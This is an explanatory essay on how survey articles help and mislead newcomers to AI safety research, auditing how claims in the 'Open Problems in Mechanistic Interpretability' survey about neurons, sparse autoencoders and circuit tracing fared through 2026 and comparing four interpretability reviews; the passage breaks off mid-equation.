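# Survey and review articles as a way into fast-moving AI safety research

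## What surveys do for a newcomer, and two ways they can mislead

A survey, or review article, organises and assesses existing research instead of reporting new results. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, newcomers from physics, law, medicine or philosophy often start with surveys to learn what researchers have found and where they disagree. One long survey with a few hundred references can save them months of searching.

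Surveys also have two weaknesses. Each describes the research as it stood on some past date, and each frames the field through its authors' definitions, categories and priorities. Newcomers have trouble noticing either problem because they don't yet know the newer work or other ways to divide the field.

### Why newcomers reach for a survey

The literature has grown too fast for anyone to read it from the beginning. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the conferences it studied accepted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers.

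Those are only the papers that went through peer review at a conference. Many results first appear as preprints, which researchers post publicly before peer review, in this field mostly on the server arXiv. AI companies publish other results on their own web pages, and much of the debate takes place on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed work, and acknowledges that it may have missed important contributions on arXiv and that it left out forums that are central for parts of the community. Waiting for peer review is not much of an option either. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), 41.9% of citations to research articles in public comments on AI regulation went to papers that were still preprints on the day of the comment. Fewer than half of those preprints have since reached a peer-reviewed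 venue, though many are recent and may yet do so.

In other disciplines a textbook would fill the gap. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the 67 resources its advisers most often recommend. The list includes courses, articles, podcasts, newsletters and fellowships, but no textbook.

### Four kinds of survey

Surveys are written for quite different purposes, and a reader who mistakes one kind for another will look in it for things it does not contain.

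A literature survey explains the methods and results in the published work on a topic. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) surveyed mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. They call it a roadmap for beginners and have new doctoral students in mind. For each technique, they explain how it works, how researchers evaluate it and what its known limits are, and they add step-by-step workflows for typical research questions. A survey like this is useful for understanding a method, but it is a weaker guide to whether specialists still think the method is worth using, because their opinion can shift without any single paper marking the change.

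An open-problems paper mainly offers a list of unsolved questions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* "forward-facing", meaning that it discusses both where the research frontier lies and which directions the field might do best to prioritise. A reader learns what a group of insiders wanted done next, but not whether outsiders would have chosen the same questions or whether anyone has since answered them. According to an unusual notice in the paper, the research organisation Apollo Research synthesised the authors' views on behalf of a funder, Schmidt Sciences, and the result does not necessarily reflect the view of any individual author. Readers could easily assume that the authors all agree, because some thirty names appear on the first page.

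In a consensus report, many experts, usually convened by governments or institutes, state shared findings or research priorities. The best-known example is the series that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the 2026 report's advisory panel. Over 100 experts contributed, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The report is written for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's web page on it. Someone choosing a thesis topic will find a careful account of the evidence on capabilities and risks, but should not expect a ranking of research questions.

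Finally, a field overview lists who is working on what, grouped by research agenda, with little assessment of the results. One example is the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, which the research group Arb Research publishes every year. In the third edition, the writers explain that they call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. They want to help new researchers orient themselves, learn the standing criticisms of each agenda and find people to talk to. They leave out security, misuse, policy and some other subjects. The review is one of the best sources of names and links for a newcomer, but it gives almost no help in judging whether a given result is true.

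### What experienced researchers advise

80,000 Hours' advisers put the *Shallow Review* under "Overviews" but file *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* under ideas for projects, next to lists of exercises and hackathons. That seems right, because *Open Problems* suits a reader who already knows the basics and needs something to work on.

Researchers in the field tend to put less weight on reading than an academic might expect. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then start small research projects of one to five days. He describes months of reading before writing any code as a common mistake among "academic types". He treats one long technical survey as a reference to consult rather than read through. He calls *Open Problems*, which he co-authored, a decent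 recent literature review, but warns that opinionated researchers wrote their own sections, so readers should not defer to it too much. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area, he replied that the recent key papers in each subfield are valuable, but that a weekend on a small project will usually teach a person more about whether the work suits them.

His advice fits mechanistic interpretability better than the rest of the field, because interpretability experiments need few resources and give quick feedback. A lawyer or an economist who wants to know what the safety literature has established can't learn that from a weekend project, and will depend on surveys for longer.

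Newcomers can also follow a reading group's curriculum. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the curriculum of an eight-week reading group at MIT, where participants meet weekly with a teaching assistant and have no work to do between meetings. The safety organisation Redwood Research ran a reading group for its fellows and published the syllabus as the *AI Futurism Reading List*. The list says that its selection reflects opinionated views and focuses on topics that Redwood works on. It also suggests that readers check how the older predictions have fared, which few surveys do.

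### How quickly reviews go out of date

A survey is out of date when later evidence would change one of its main statements, not when new papers would only lengthen its reference list. In a growing field, every survey is incomplete within weeks, but most of what it misses makes no difference to a beginner.

The most careful measurement of how reviews age comes from medicine. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson, Ansari and colleagues (2007) examined 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005. A systematic review searches the literature by a stated method, and these also pooled clinical trial results into a numerical estimate of how well a drug, device or procedure works. The median review covered 13 studies and 2,663 patients. The team then looked for later trials to determine when, if ever, the new evidence justified an update.

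They accepted two kinds of signal. A quantitative signal was a change in the statistical significance of a main outcome or of mortality, or a change of at least 50% in effect size. Qualitative signals included new information about harm, a substantially different account of how effective the treatment was, and caveats that would affect a doctor's decision. They then used survival analysis, which estimates how long subjects last before some event, to turn the dates of these signals into a lifespan.

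Half the reviews lasted 5.5 years or more without a signal (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years), and 57 of the 100 eventually received one. A signal came within two years of publication for 23% of the reviews, within one year for 15%, and before publication for 7%. Reviews of cardiovascular treatments went out of date fastest, at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and reviews whose original studies disagreed with one another did so about twice as fast as those whose studies agreed. No feature of a review predicted whether it would receive a signal within two years, so a reader could not have identified the short-lived ones by examining them.

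The team also counted from the date the reviewers had stopped searching, and the reviews then appeared to last longer, with 4% having a signal within one year and 11% within two. Much of the apparent rapid ageing after publication was therefore due to the delay between search and publication.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a signal. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews that Cochrane, an international organisation for evidence in health care, published in 2010. By June 2017 their authors had updated 293 of them. Of those updates, 204 pooled trial results for a main outcome, and the conclusion changed in 8 of the 204, or about 4%, compared with 57% in Shojania's sample. A new warning about side effects counts towards the 57% but would not necessarily count towards the 4%. The samples also differ, and 111 of the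 204 Cochrane updates added no new trials to the main analysis, which made a changed conclusion unlikely.

### From evidence cutoff to the day of reading

A survey's evidence cutoff, the date its authors stopped considering new work, is often months before publication. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 medical reviews from 2009 to 2011 and found a median of 5.1 months from the last search to acceptance and 8.0 months to first publication, with a maximum of almost four years. Fewer than half gave the search date in the abstract.

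In AI safety, preprints shorten the wait, but a journal version often follows. One outlet is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal that accepts surveys. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the editors aim to reach a decision about nine weeks after submission, but they don't keep to that schedule when the main text exceeds 12 pages, as it commonly does in surveys. The table follows a hypothetical survey through the process, assuming four months of writing and six months of review.

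| Date | Event | Age of the newest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Evidence cutoff: the authors stop adding new work | 0 months |
| 1 November 2025 | The authors post the preprint and submit it to TMLR | 4 months |
| 3 January 2026 | Nine weeks have passed; review of the long manuscript continues | 6 months |
| 1 May 2026 | TMLR publishes the final version | 10 months |
| 5 December 2026 | A newcomer reads it | 17 months |

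The newcomer sees "May 2026" on the first page and assumes the survey is seven months old. Authors can narrow the gap by adding recent work during review, when TMLR allows revisions. After publication, the editors permit changes only in exceptional cases. As a real example, Sharkey and colleagues posted *Open Problems* on 27 January 2025, so everything in that first version is at least 22 months old to someone reading it in December 2026.

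### Why the medical figures may not carry over

There are several reasons not to estimate the lifespan of an AI safety survey by taking Shojania's 5.5 years and shortening it somewhat for a faster field.

The medical reviews pooled trials of one treatment into a single number, and anyone can calculate how much a later trial changes it. Most AI safety surveys contain no such number. Their main claims are about which methods work, which problems are hard and what deserves attention, and it takes judgement to decide whether new evidence has overturned a claim like that. Shojania's team listed the lack of subject experts among the limits of their own study, and that lack would matter more in a similar study of AI safety surveys.

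Developers also replace their language models within months, whereas a blood-pressure drug is the same compound ten years later. Rai and colleagues note that many interpretability findings come from toy or small models, and that it is an open question whether other models have the same internal mechanisms. A survey can therefore report an experiment correctly and still mislead a reader about current systems.

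The volume of new papers also suggests that surveys go out of date faster in this field. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* mentions an estimate that reviews in areas with a high rate of publication have a median survival of just under three years. When its authors returned to a review of nerve pain in animals after three years, they found 11,000 new publications to screen. AI safety is presumably one of these fast-moving areas, since its number of conference papers grew 38-fold in five years.

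However, medical reviews go out of date partly because other teams test the same treatment again and get a different answer. The pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers coded. If few researchers repeat one another's experiments, a wrong result can stay in the surveys undetected for years, and those surveys would still count as up to date by Shojania's method. A pilot is thin evidence for a whole field, but it is a reason to distrust any low measured rate of ageing in AI safety.

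### What a review does to the papers it covers

Framing is harder to measure than age. The best large-scale attempt is *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021), in which two sociologists examined what happens to research papers after a review article cites them. Their data covered 5.9 million articles in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted as reviews only articles in journals published by Annual Reviews, which invites established experts to summarise their fields.

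On average, papers received fewer citations after a review cited them, because later authors cited the review instead. McMahan and McFarland modelled each paper's citations year by year, excluding citations from the reviews themselves and allowing for the usual rise and fall in attention as a paper ages. They also controlled for how often a paper appeared in reference lists beside reviewed work, as a proxy for how likely a review was to cite it. After its first citation in a review, a paper at the model's baseline received about 11% fewer citations in every following year. Among the papers that reviews did cite, which differ from the baseline in length, journal and other ways, the median loss was nearly 40% for each review.

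About 30% of reviewed papers gained at least a few citations instead of losing them. To find out why, McMahan and McFarland mapped which papers were cited together in the seven years before and after each review. They compared some 6,500 reviewed topics with similar unreviewed ones. Before a review, the typical topic consisted of several tight, loosely linked clusters of papers. Afterwards, the clusters loosened and attention concentrated on a few hub papers. The papers most likely to become hubs were already well connected and linked different clusters. Papers deep inside one cluster tended to lose attention, even if they were solid.

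The effects on any single paper's position are small, as McMahan and McFarland acknowledge. Some of the loosening would also have happened without a review, since their estimate of it fell by about two thirds once they compared like with like. The study does show that a review changes the field it describes, but it measures attention, not accuracy, so it cannot show that the reviewers chose badly. McMahan wrote more bluntly on the LSE Impact Blog that reviews shape young subfields "through the eyes of their authors" and may thereby reinforce existing barriers of gender or race.

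It is uncertain whether AI safety surveys have the same power. The study's citation database leaves out conference proceedings, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work, and an Annual Reviews article has an authority that an uninvited preprint lacks. But journals in this field do ask surveys to frame the research and not just summarize it. TMLR's editors, for example, want surveys that draw previously unreported connections, highlight trends or suggest open problems.

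The boundary of the subject is also a choice of this kind. In 2025 the conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* accepted 1,282 papers on AI safety and 1,213 on AI ethics, but only 63 of all the safety papers since 2020 appeared at the three specialised ethics venues. A newcomer whose survey covers only "safety" may never learn that there is an ethics literature of about the same size. Arb Research admits that its section on interpretability is not conceptually clean, and refers readers who want a firmer scheme to the *Open Problems* paper, among others, for "strong frames which are not useful for descriptive purposes".

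## "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability": what two years did to its claims

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is easier to check for outdated claims than most surveys. It has two versions, a January 2025 preprint and a September 2025 version in the journal TMLR, and both make many definite claims about which methods work. Specialists, including some who co-wrote the survey, have since tested several of those claims.

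### The authors and their division of the subject

Of the 29 people who wrote the survey, 13 worked at non-profit research organisations, nine at universities and seven at companies. Apollo Research employed six of the 13, including both corresponding authors. The company researchers came from Anthropic (three), Google DeepMind (two) and the start-ups Goodfire and Leap Laboratories (one each). Most of the 29 had developed or used the methods it reviewed, so they knew the weaknesses well but had less reason than outsiders to ask whether the research was worth pursuing at all.

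In the January version, Sharkey and colleagues give 17 pages to methods, nine to applications such as monitoring an AI system for signs of dangerous behaviour, and three to policy and philosophy. They divide the methods into two approaches.

Reverse engineering starts from the network and has three steps. Researchers split the network into simpler parts (decomposition), propose what each part does (description), and test the proposal (validation). For example, if they think a part detects French text, they can switch it off and check whether the model gets worse only at French. If the proposal fails the test, they return to an earlier step.

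Concept-based interpretability starts from a human idea, such as whether a sentence is true. Researchers label examples, record the network's internal activity on each, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from that activity. A probe can find only what researchers thought to label, and it may pick up a correlation that the network never uses.

The paper devotes about twelve pages to reverse engineering and about two to the concept-based approach. A newcomer will conclude that the field's central problem is finding the right parts, because description and validation both depend on them.

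### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the obvious parts to try. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. Some neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these polysemantic. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers could not tell from its activation alone which of the two the network had recognised.

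The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons represents a cat by the activations (1, 0), a car by (−0.5, 0.87) and grass by (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The first neuron has the same activation, −0.5, for cars and grass, so it can't be used on its own to distinguish them.

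A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and fᵢ for the latents. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises having many latents active at once, and λ sets how much that matters. In the example, the encoder can measure how far the activations point along each of the three arrows and replace negative results with zero.

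| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Cat" latent | "Car" latent | "Grass" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With one concept in the picture, the latents identify it and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly. With two, the right latents activate at only half strength, and the rebuilt activations are half as large as they should be. The method therefore depends on few concepts being present at a time. Real sparse autoencoders have thousands or millions of unnamed latents, and researchers look at the inputs that activate each one and guess what it represents.

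Anthropic (2023) helped turn the field towards sparse autoencoders. Its researchers wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and instead trained a sparse autoencoder on a tiny one-layer language model. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" calls the whole family of methods sparse dictionary learning. The family includes transcoders, a variant that predicts the activations of a later layer.

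### Six statements from January 2025

The table lists six of the survey's central statements. "Standing" means that later evidence supports the statement or does not affect it, "contested" means that there is serious evidence on both sides, and "overtaken" means that the January wording would mislead a reader today.

| Statement in January 2025 | Change in September 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
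| Networks do not naturally decompose into components such as neurons | One reference added | Contested |
| Sparse dictionary learning is a leading way to decompose them | None | Contested |
| Sparse dictionary learning has eight substantial limits | Almost none | Standing |
| It is not straightforward to turn representations spread across layers into causal descriptions | A clause on recent progress | Overtaken |
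| To understand these models, researchers must be able to reverse engineer them | A warning that complete reverse engineering may fail | Contested |
| Researchers often take hypotheses for conclusions, and their tools have not proved consistently useful in fair comparisons | None | Standing |

### The return of the neuron

Both versions have a section headed "Networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components". In it, Sharkey and colleagues call dividing a network into neurons, attention heads or layers "the naive approach", because single neurons respond to several kinds of features. For artificial networks, they support this with three papers from 2015 to 2017, which predate today's language models. They add that attention heads, which move information between words in a language model, do no better.

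The first strong evidence against the statement came a year after the preprint. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They found neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, so an explanation that uses neurons need not have more parts than one that uses the autoencoders' latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

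Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in October 2026. He had helped establish the old view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found one of its standard examples, a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says they misread the circuit, since no later part of the network uses that combination. His new explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review.

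Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for most of the mess in its later layers. When he and others first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He then retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated concepts, which is what superposition would predict.

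Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. He counts each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

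These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, while a stricter judge could count two or three. He says the percentages change with the threshold, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His colleagues followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, a second model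 predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which made the task easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. The team concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One of its members, Tom McGrath, is also an author of *Open Problems*.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) may have made the most useful contribution to the dispute by changing the question. Earlier work mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model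 towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025) correctly reported that neurons respond to several kinds of input, but it may have gone too far in concluding that researchers can't use them as units of analysis.

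Other specialists are unconvinced. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another of the survey's authors, thinks Cammarata's claim stretches "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* also relays two objections from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, because someone might know the main job of most neurons and still not know how billions of interactions between them produce an answer.

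*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. In the model Goodfire tested, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's own rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes an expert that is always on.

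This result comes from a pseudonymous group on LessWrong, has had little scrutiny, and addresses only how many neurons matter at a time. The group has announced a separate test of Cammarata's 90% but has not yet published it. Companies' private models are another gap. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's work to transfer to them, but points out that nobody outside the companies can tell.

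### The changing reputation of sparse autoencoders

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning "a leading decomposition method" and the most popular set of unsupervised decomposition methods in the field, but they also devoted several pages to its problems.

Sparse autoencoders had large reconstruction errors. When researchers inserted one with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. In the much smaller GPT-2, performance fell by 10% with an autoencoder trained on data from the task at hand, and by 40% with one trained on the full range of text.

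Sparsity was also a doubtful proxy for interpretability. A larger autoencoder may split one "cat" latent into separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. A latent for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because a separate "elephant" latent covers it. In both cases the latents are sparser but not obviously closer to how the network works.

The concept a researcher needs is also often missing. Autoencoders trained on general text had no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat conversations did. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" describes this as troubling, because the latents were supposed to be the network's basic units and should not change with the data used to find them. The other limits are that the method is costly, assumes that networks represent concepts as straight-line directions, does not explain how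 features are arranged relative to one another, is hard to apply to every part of a network, and describes activations rather than the mechanisms that produce them.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results. They had trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's latents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than a plain linear probe on the model's own activations. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Two of its members, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, had co-written the survey.

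In the same month, Anthropic had its most visible success with a related method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) used transcoders that span several layers to draw attribution graphs, which show which features influence which others as the model produces an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had an intermediate step for Texas before the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with another state inside the model, the answer changed to that state's capital. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

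The paper's list of limits has held up well. Later work hasn't removed the reconstruction error or the dependence on training data, and DeepMind's experiment is a clear case of latents that don't contain what a task needs. Researchers disagree about whether sparse dictionary learning is still "a leading method". Shone and Dunlap wrote in November 2026 that many interpretability tools still rely on learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, and that few use neurons, though they argued for changing this.

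### Tracing a computation through the layers

The fourth statement is the only one that Sharkey and colleagues themselves had to soften. In January they wrote that it was not straightforward to translate representations spread over several layers into causal descriptions of what a network does. In the September version they added that "some recent work makes progress toward this", and cited the methods paper behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who worked on the Anthropic project, are also authors of the survey.

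Even the September wording is now too cautious. Arora and colleagues built a complete pipeline that traces circuits through neurons without first training a second network, and applied it to one of the tasks from Anthropic's study. Researchers can now trace a computation through a language model in more than one way and test the result by intervening on the model.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" also made a broader criticism of circuit research, which is still fair. It called much of that research "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys where the light is good, because researchers had picked tasks that were simple to define and study. Capitals and grammar are tasks of that kind, and Anthropic's study did not produce a satisfying account for three quarters of its prompts.

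### Whether researchers need to reverse engineer a model at all

Both versions of "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" say that researchers must be able to reverse engineer AI models, because the models may solve problems in ways that no human would guess. Their example is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that learned to add numbers on a clock face (so that 9 + 5 = 2) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards, and a probe would not have found it because nobody would have thought to look for it.

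In September, Sharkey and colleagues added a paragraph saying that complete reverse engineering might fail because the parts of a very large network could be too complex or too numerous to be useful. The neuron counts from Gemma 3 suggest what "too numerous" might mean. An explanation with 286,000 components for each token is of little use to a human reader, even if each component is clear.

Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Conmy and their colleagues said they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now start from a concrete safety problem and use the simplest method that makes measurable progress on it, whether or not the method reveals a mechanism. Nanda and Conmy had also co-written the survey, so a newcomer who took its three steps as the field's common programme would not have expected this change.

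Cammarata draws the opposite conclusion from his results. If neurons are already readable, researchers can skip the hardest step, decomposition, and the prospects for understanding whole networks are far better than he had feared. The disagreement is partly about what would count as success. A probe can be enough for a company that wants to detect harmful requests, but ruling out hidden goals in a model requires knowing much more about what the parts do together.

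### Hypotheses and fair comparisons

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace", and they kept the sentence in September. Later evidence supports this claim. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead fish because of a statistical error that was common at the time. The paper describes similar failures in interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights, which have learned nothing to explain.

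The neuron dispute is an example. If Cammarata is right, much of the field accepted superposition in image models based on one circuit, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. His own percentages now need the kind of test that the earlier claim did not get.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" also called for fair comparisons with simpler methods on realistic tasks, where interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful. DeepMind's negative results came from one such comparison. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides another, for individual neurons. These detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and neurons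 helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These results are better than those the survey described, but still mixed.

### What the journal version updated

The journal version's date, September 2025, is a poor guide to the age of its evidence. In the introduction and methods section, which make up more than half of the main text, the January version cites more than 200 works, six of them from 2025. The September version cites nine from 2025, so the share is a few per cent in both.

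"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" gained about 15 citations in these sections during review. All but three are to works from 2024 or earlier, the oldest from 2009, and many concern older ways of attributing a network's output to its inputs. This suggests that the reviewers asked mainly for missing background. The September account of sparse dictionary learning omits DeepMind's negative results, which were by then five months old and partly the work of two of the survey's co-authors. For most purposes, the survey's evidence still ended in January 2025.

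### Do lists of weaknesses age better?

One could defend *Open Problems* on the grounds that it listed the limits of sparse autoencoders and never recommended them, and that such a list should age better than a recommendation. The audit partly supports this. All eight limits still stand, and they gave a newcomer reading in January 2025 good reasons for caution before DeepMind published its results.

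However, some of the statements survived because they are hard to refute. The claim that something "remains an open problem" stays true until the problem is completely solved. The reconstruction errors in GPT-4 and GPT-2 are more informative, since a better autoencoder could have made them obsolete.

A list of weaknesses also influences what readers choose to work on. The January version gives sparse dictionary learning about four pages, and neurons, attention heads and layers less than one page combined. Someone looking for a project would have found several ways to repair sparse autoencoders and a firm statement that neurons were the naive choice. The paper examined the popular method carefully but treated the case against its main rival as settled, citing three old references. That short dismissal has held up less well than the long critique.

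In September, Sharkey and colleagues added a recommendation to "explore very different approaches" to decomposition. They named methods that split up a network's parameters, including one Sharkey had helped develop, and methods that describe the local functions a network computes. They did not suggest going back to neurons.

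## Four interpretability reviews that divide one field differently

In January 2025, *Open Problems*, by Sharkey and colleagues, cited nine recent reviews of interpretability and related topics. Four reviews from April to August 2024 discuss many of the same experiments, but organize them so differently that their readers would form different ideas of what the field is.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews interpretability research for its relevance to safety. Javier Ferrando and colleagues wrote a technical primer on transformer language models, and Rai and colleagues wrote a guide for beginners. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organizes the literature around cause and effect.

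| Review | How it divides the field | Intended reader | What it covers or counts as mechanistic | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | By approach, from a model's outward behaviour to its inner mechanisms | AI researchers and practitioners | Attempts to specify a network's whole computation, with a strong safety motive | Applications outside safety |
| Ferrando and colleagues | By technique | People who want a concise technical introduction | Work on the inner workings of transformer language models | Applications, and most discussion of future research |
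| Rai and colleagues | By research question | Beginners, such as new doctoral students | Any work that describes a model's internals | Networks other than language models |
| Mueller and colleagues | By the part of the network under test, and the method of finding it | Researchers planning a study | Work that traces causes through a network | A section on safety |

The gaps the table lists for the safety review and the primer are the judgement of Rai and colleagues, who were comparing both with their own survey. Their main complaint was that the two are "technique-centric", or arranged by method, so a reader has to know already which method to look up. Someone who starts with a question, such as whether a model recognises Python code, will find the relevant material faster in a review that begins with questions.

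In the causal account, a mediator is anything inside a network that lies on the causal path from input to output. It can be a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). Mueller and colleagues describe choosing among these as a trade-off. A network has few layers, so a researcher can test every one, but learning that a certain layer matters explains little. Neurons are smaller units and still finite in number, but many respond to unrelated things. Directions often match human concepts better, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding the right ones usually requires training a second model.

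This scheme gave neurons a larger place than *Open Problems* did a few months later. Mueller and colleagues call the neuron a natural choice of mediator, set out its advantages before its faults, and suggest training networks so that concepts line up with neurons. Bereska and Gavves also left the question fairly open. They present superposition as one of three possible reasons why neurons respond to several things. Another is that random noise during training makes a network spread a concept over several neurons. Either review would have partly prepared readers for the field's return to neurons in 2026.

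The reviews also disagree about when the field began. Rai and colleagues take their basic concepts from a 2020 article by Chris Olah and others, which they call one of the earliest studies in mechanistic interpretability. Mueller and colleagues go back to the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. That paper examines every weight in a small network to see what rule the network had learned, and Mueller and colleagues write that this "arguably represents the first mechanistic interpretability study". A newcomer who starts in 2020 has much less to read but misses most of what language researchers had learned by then.

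### Probing in four places

The technique of probing shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that a text is Python code, an example that Rai and colleagues use. She collects 1,000 snippets, half of them Python, and records the model's activations h at one layer for each. She then trains a probe on 800 of them. In the simplest case the probe computes

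p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies 97% of the other 200 snippets correctly, that layer contains information about whether the text is Python.

The model may still make no use of that information. To find out, the researcher can delete the part of the activations that the probe relies on,

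h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether the model behaves differently. Mueller and colleagues measure the difference as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

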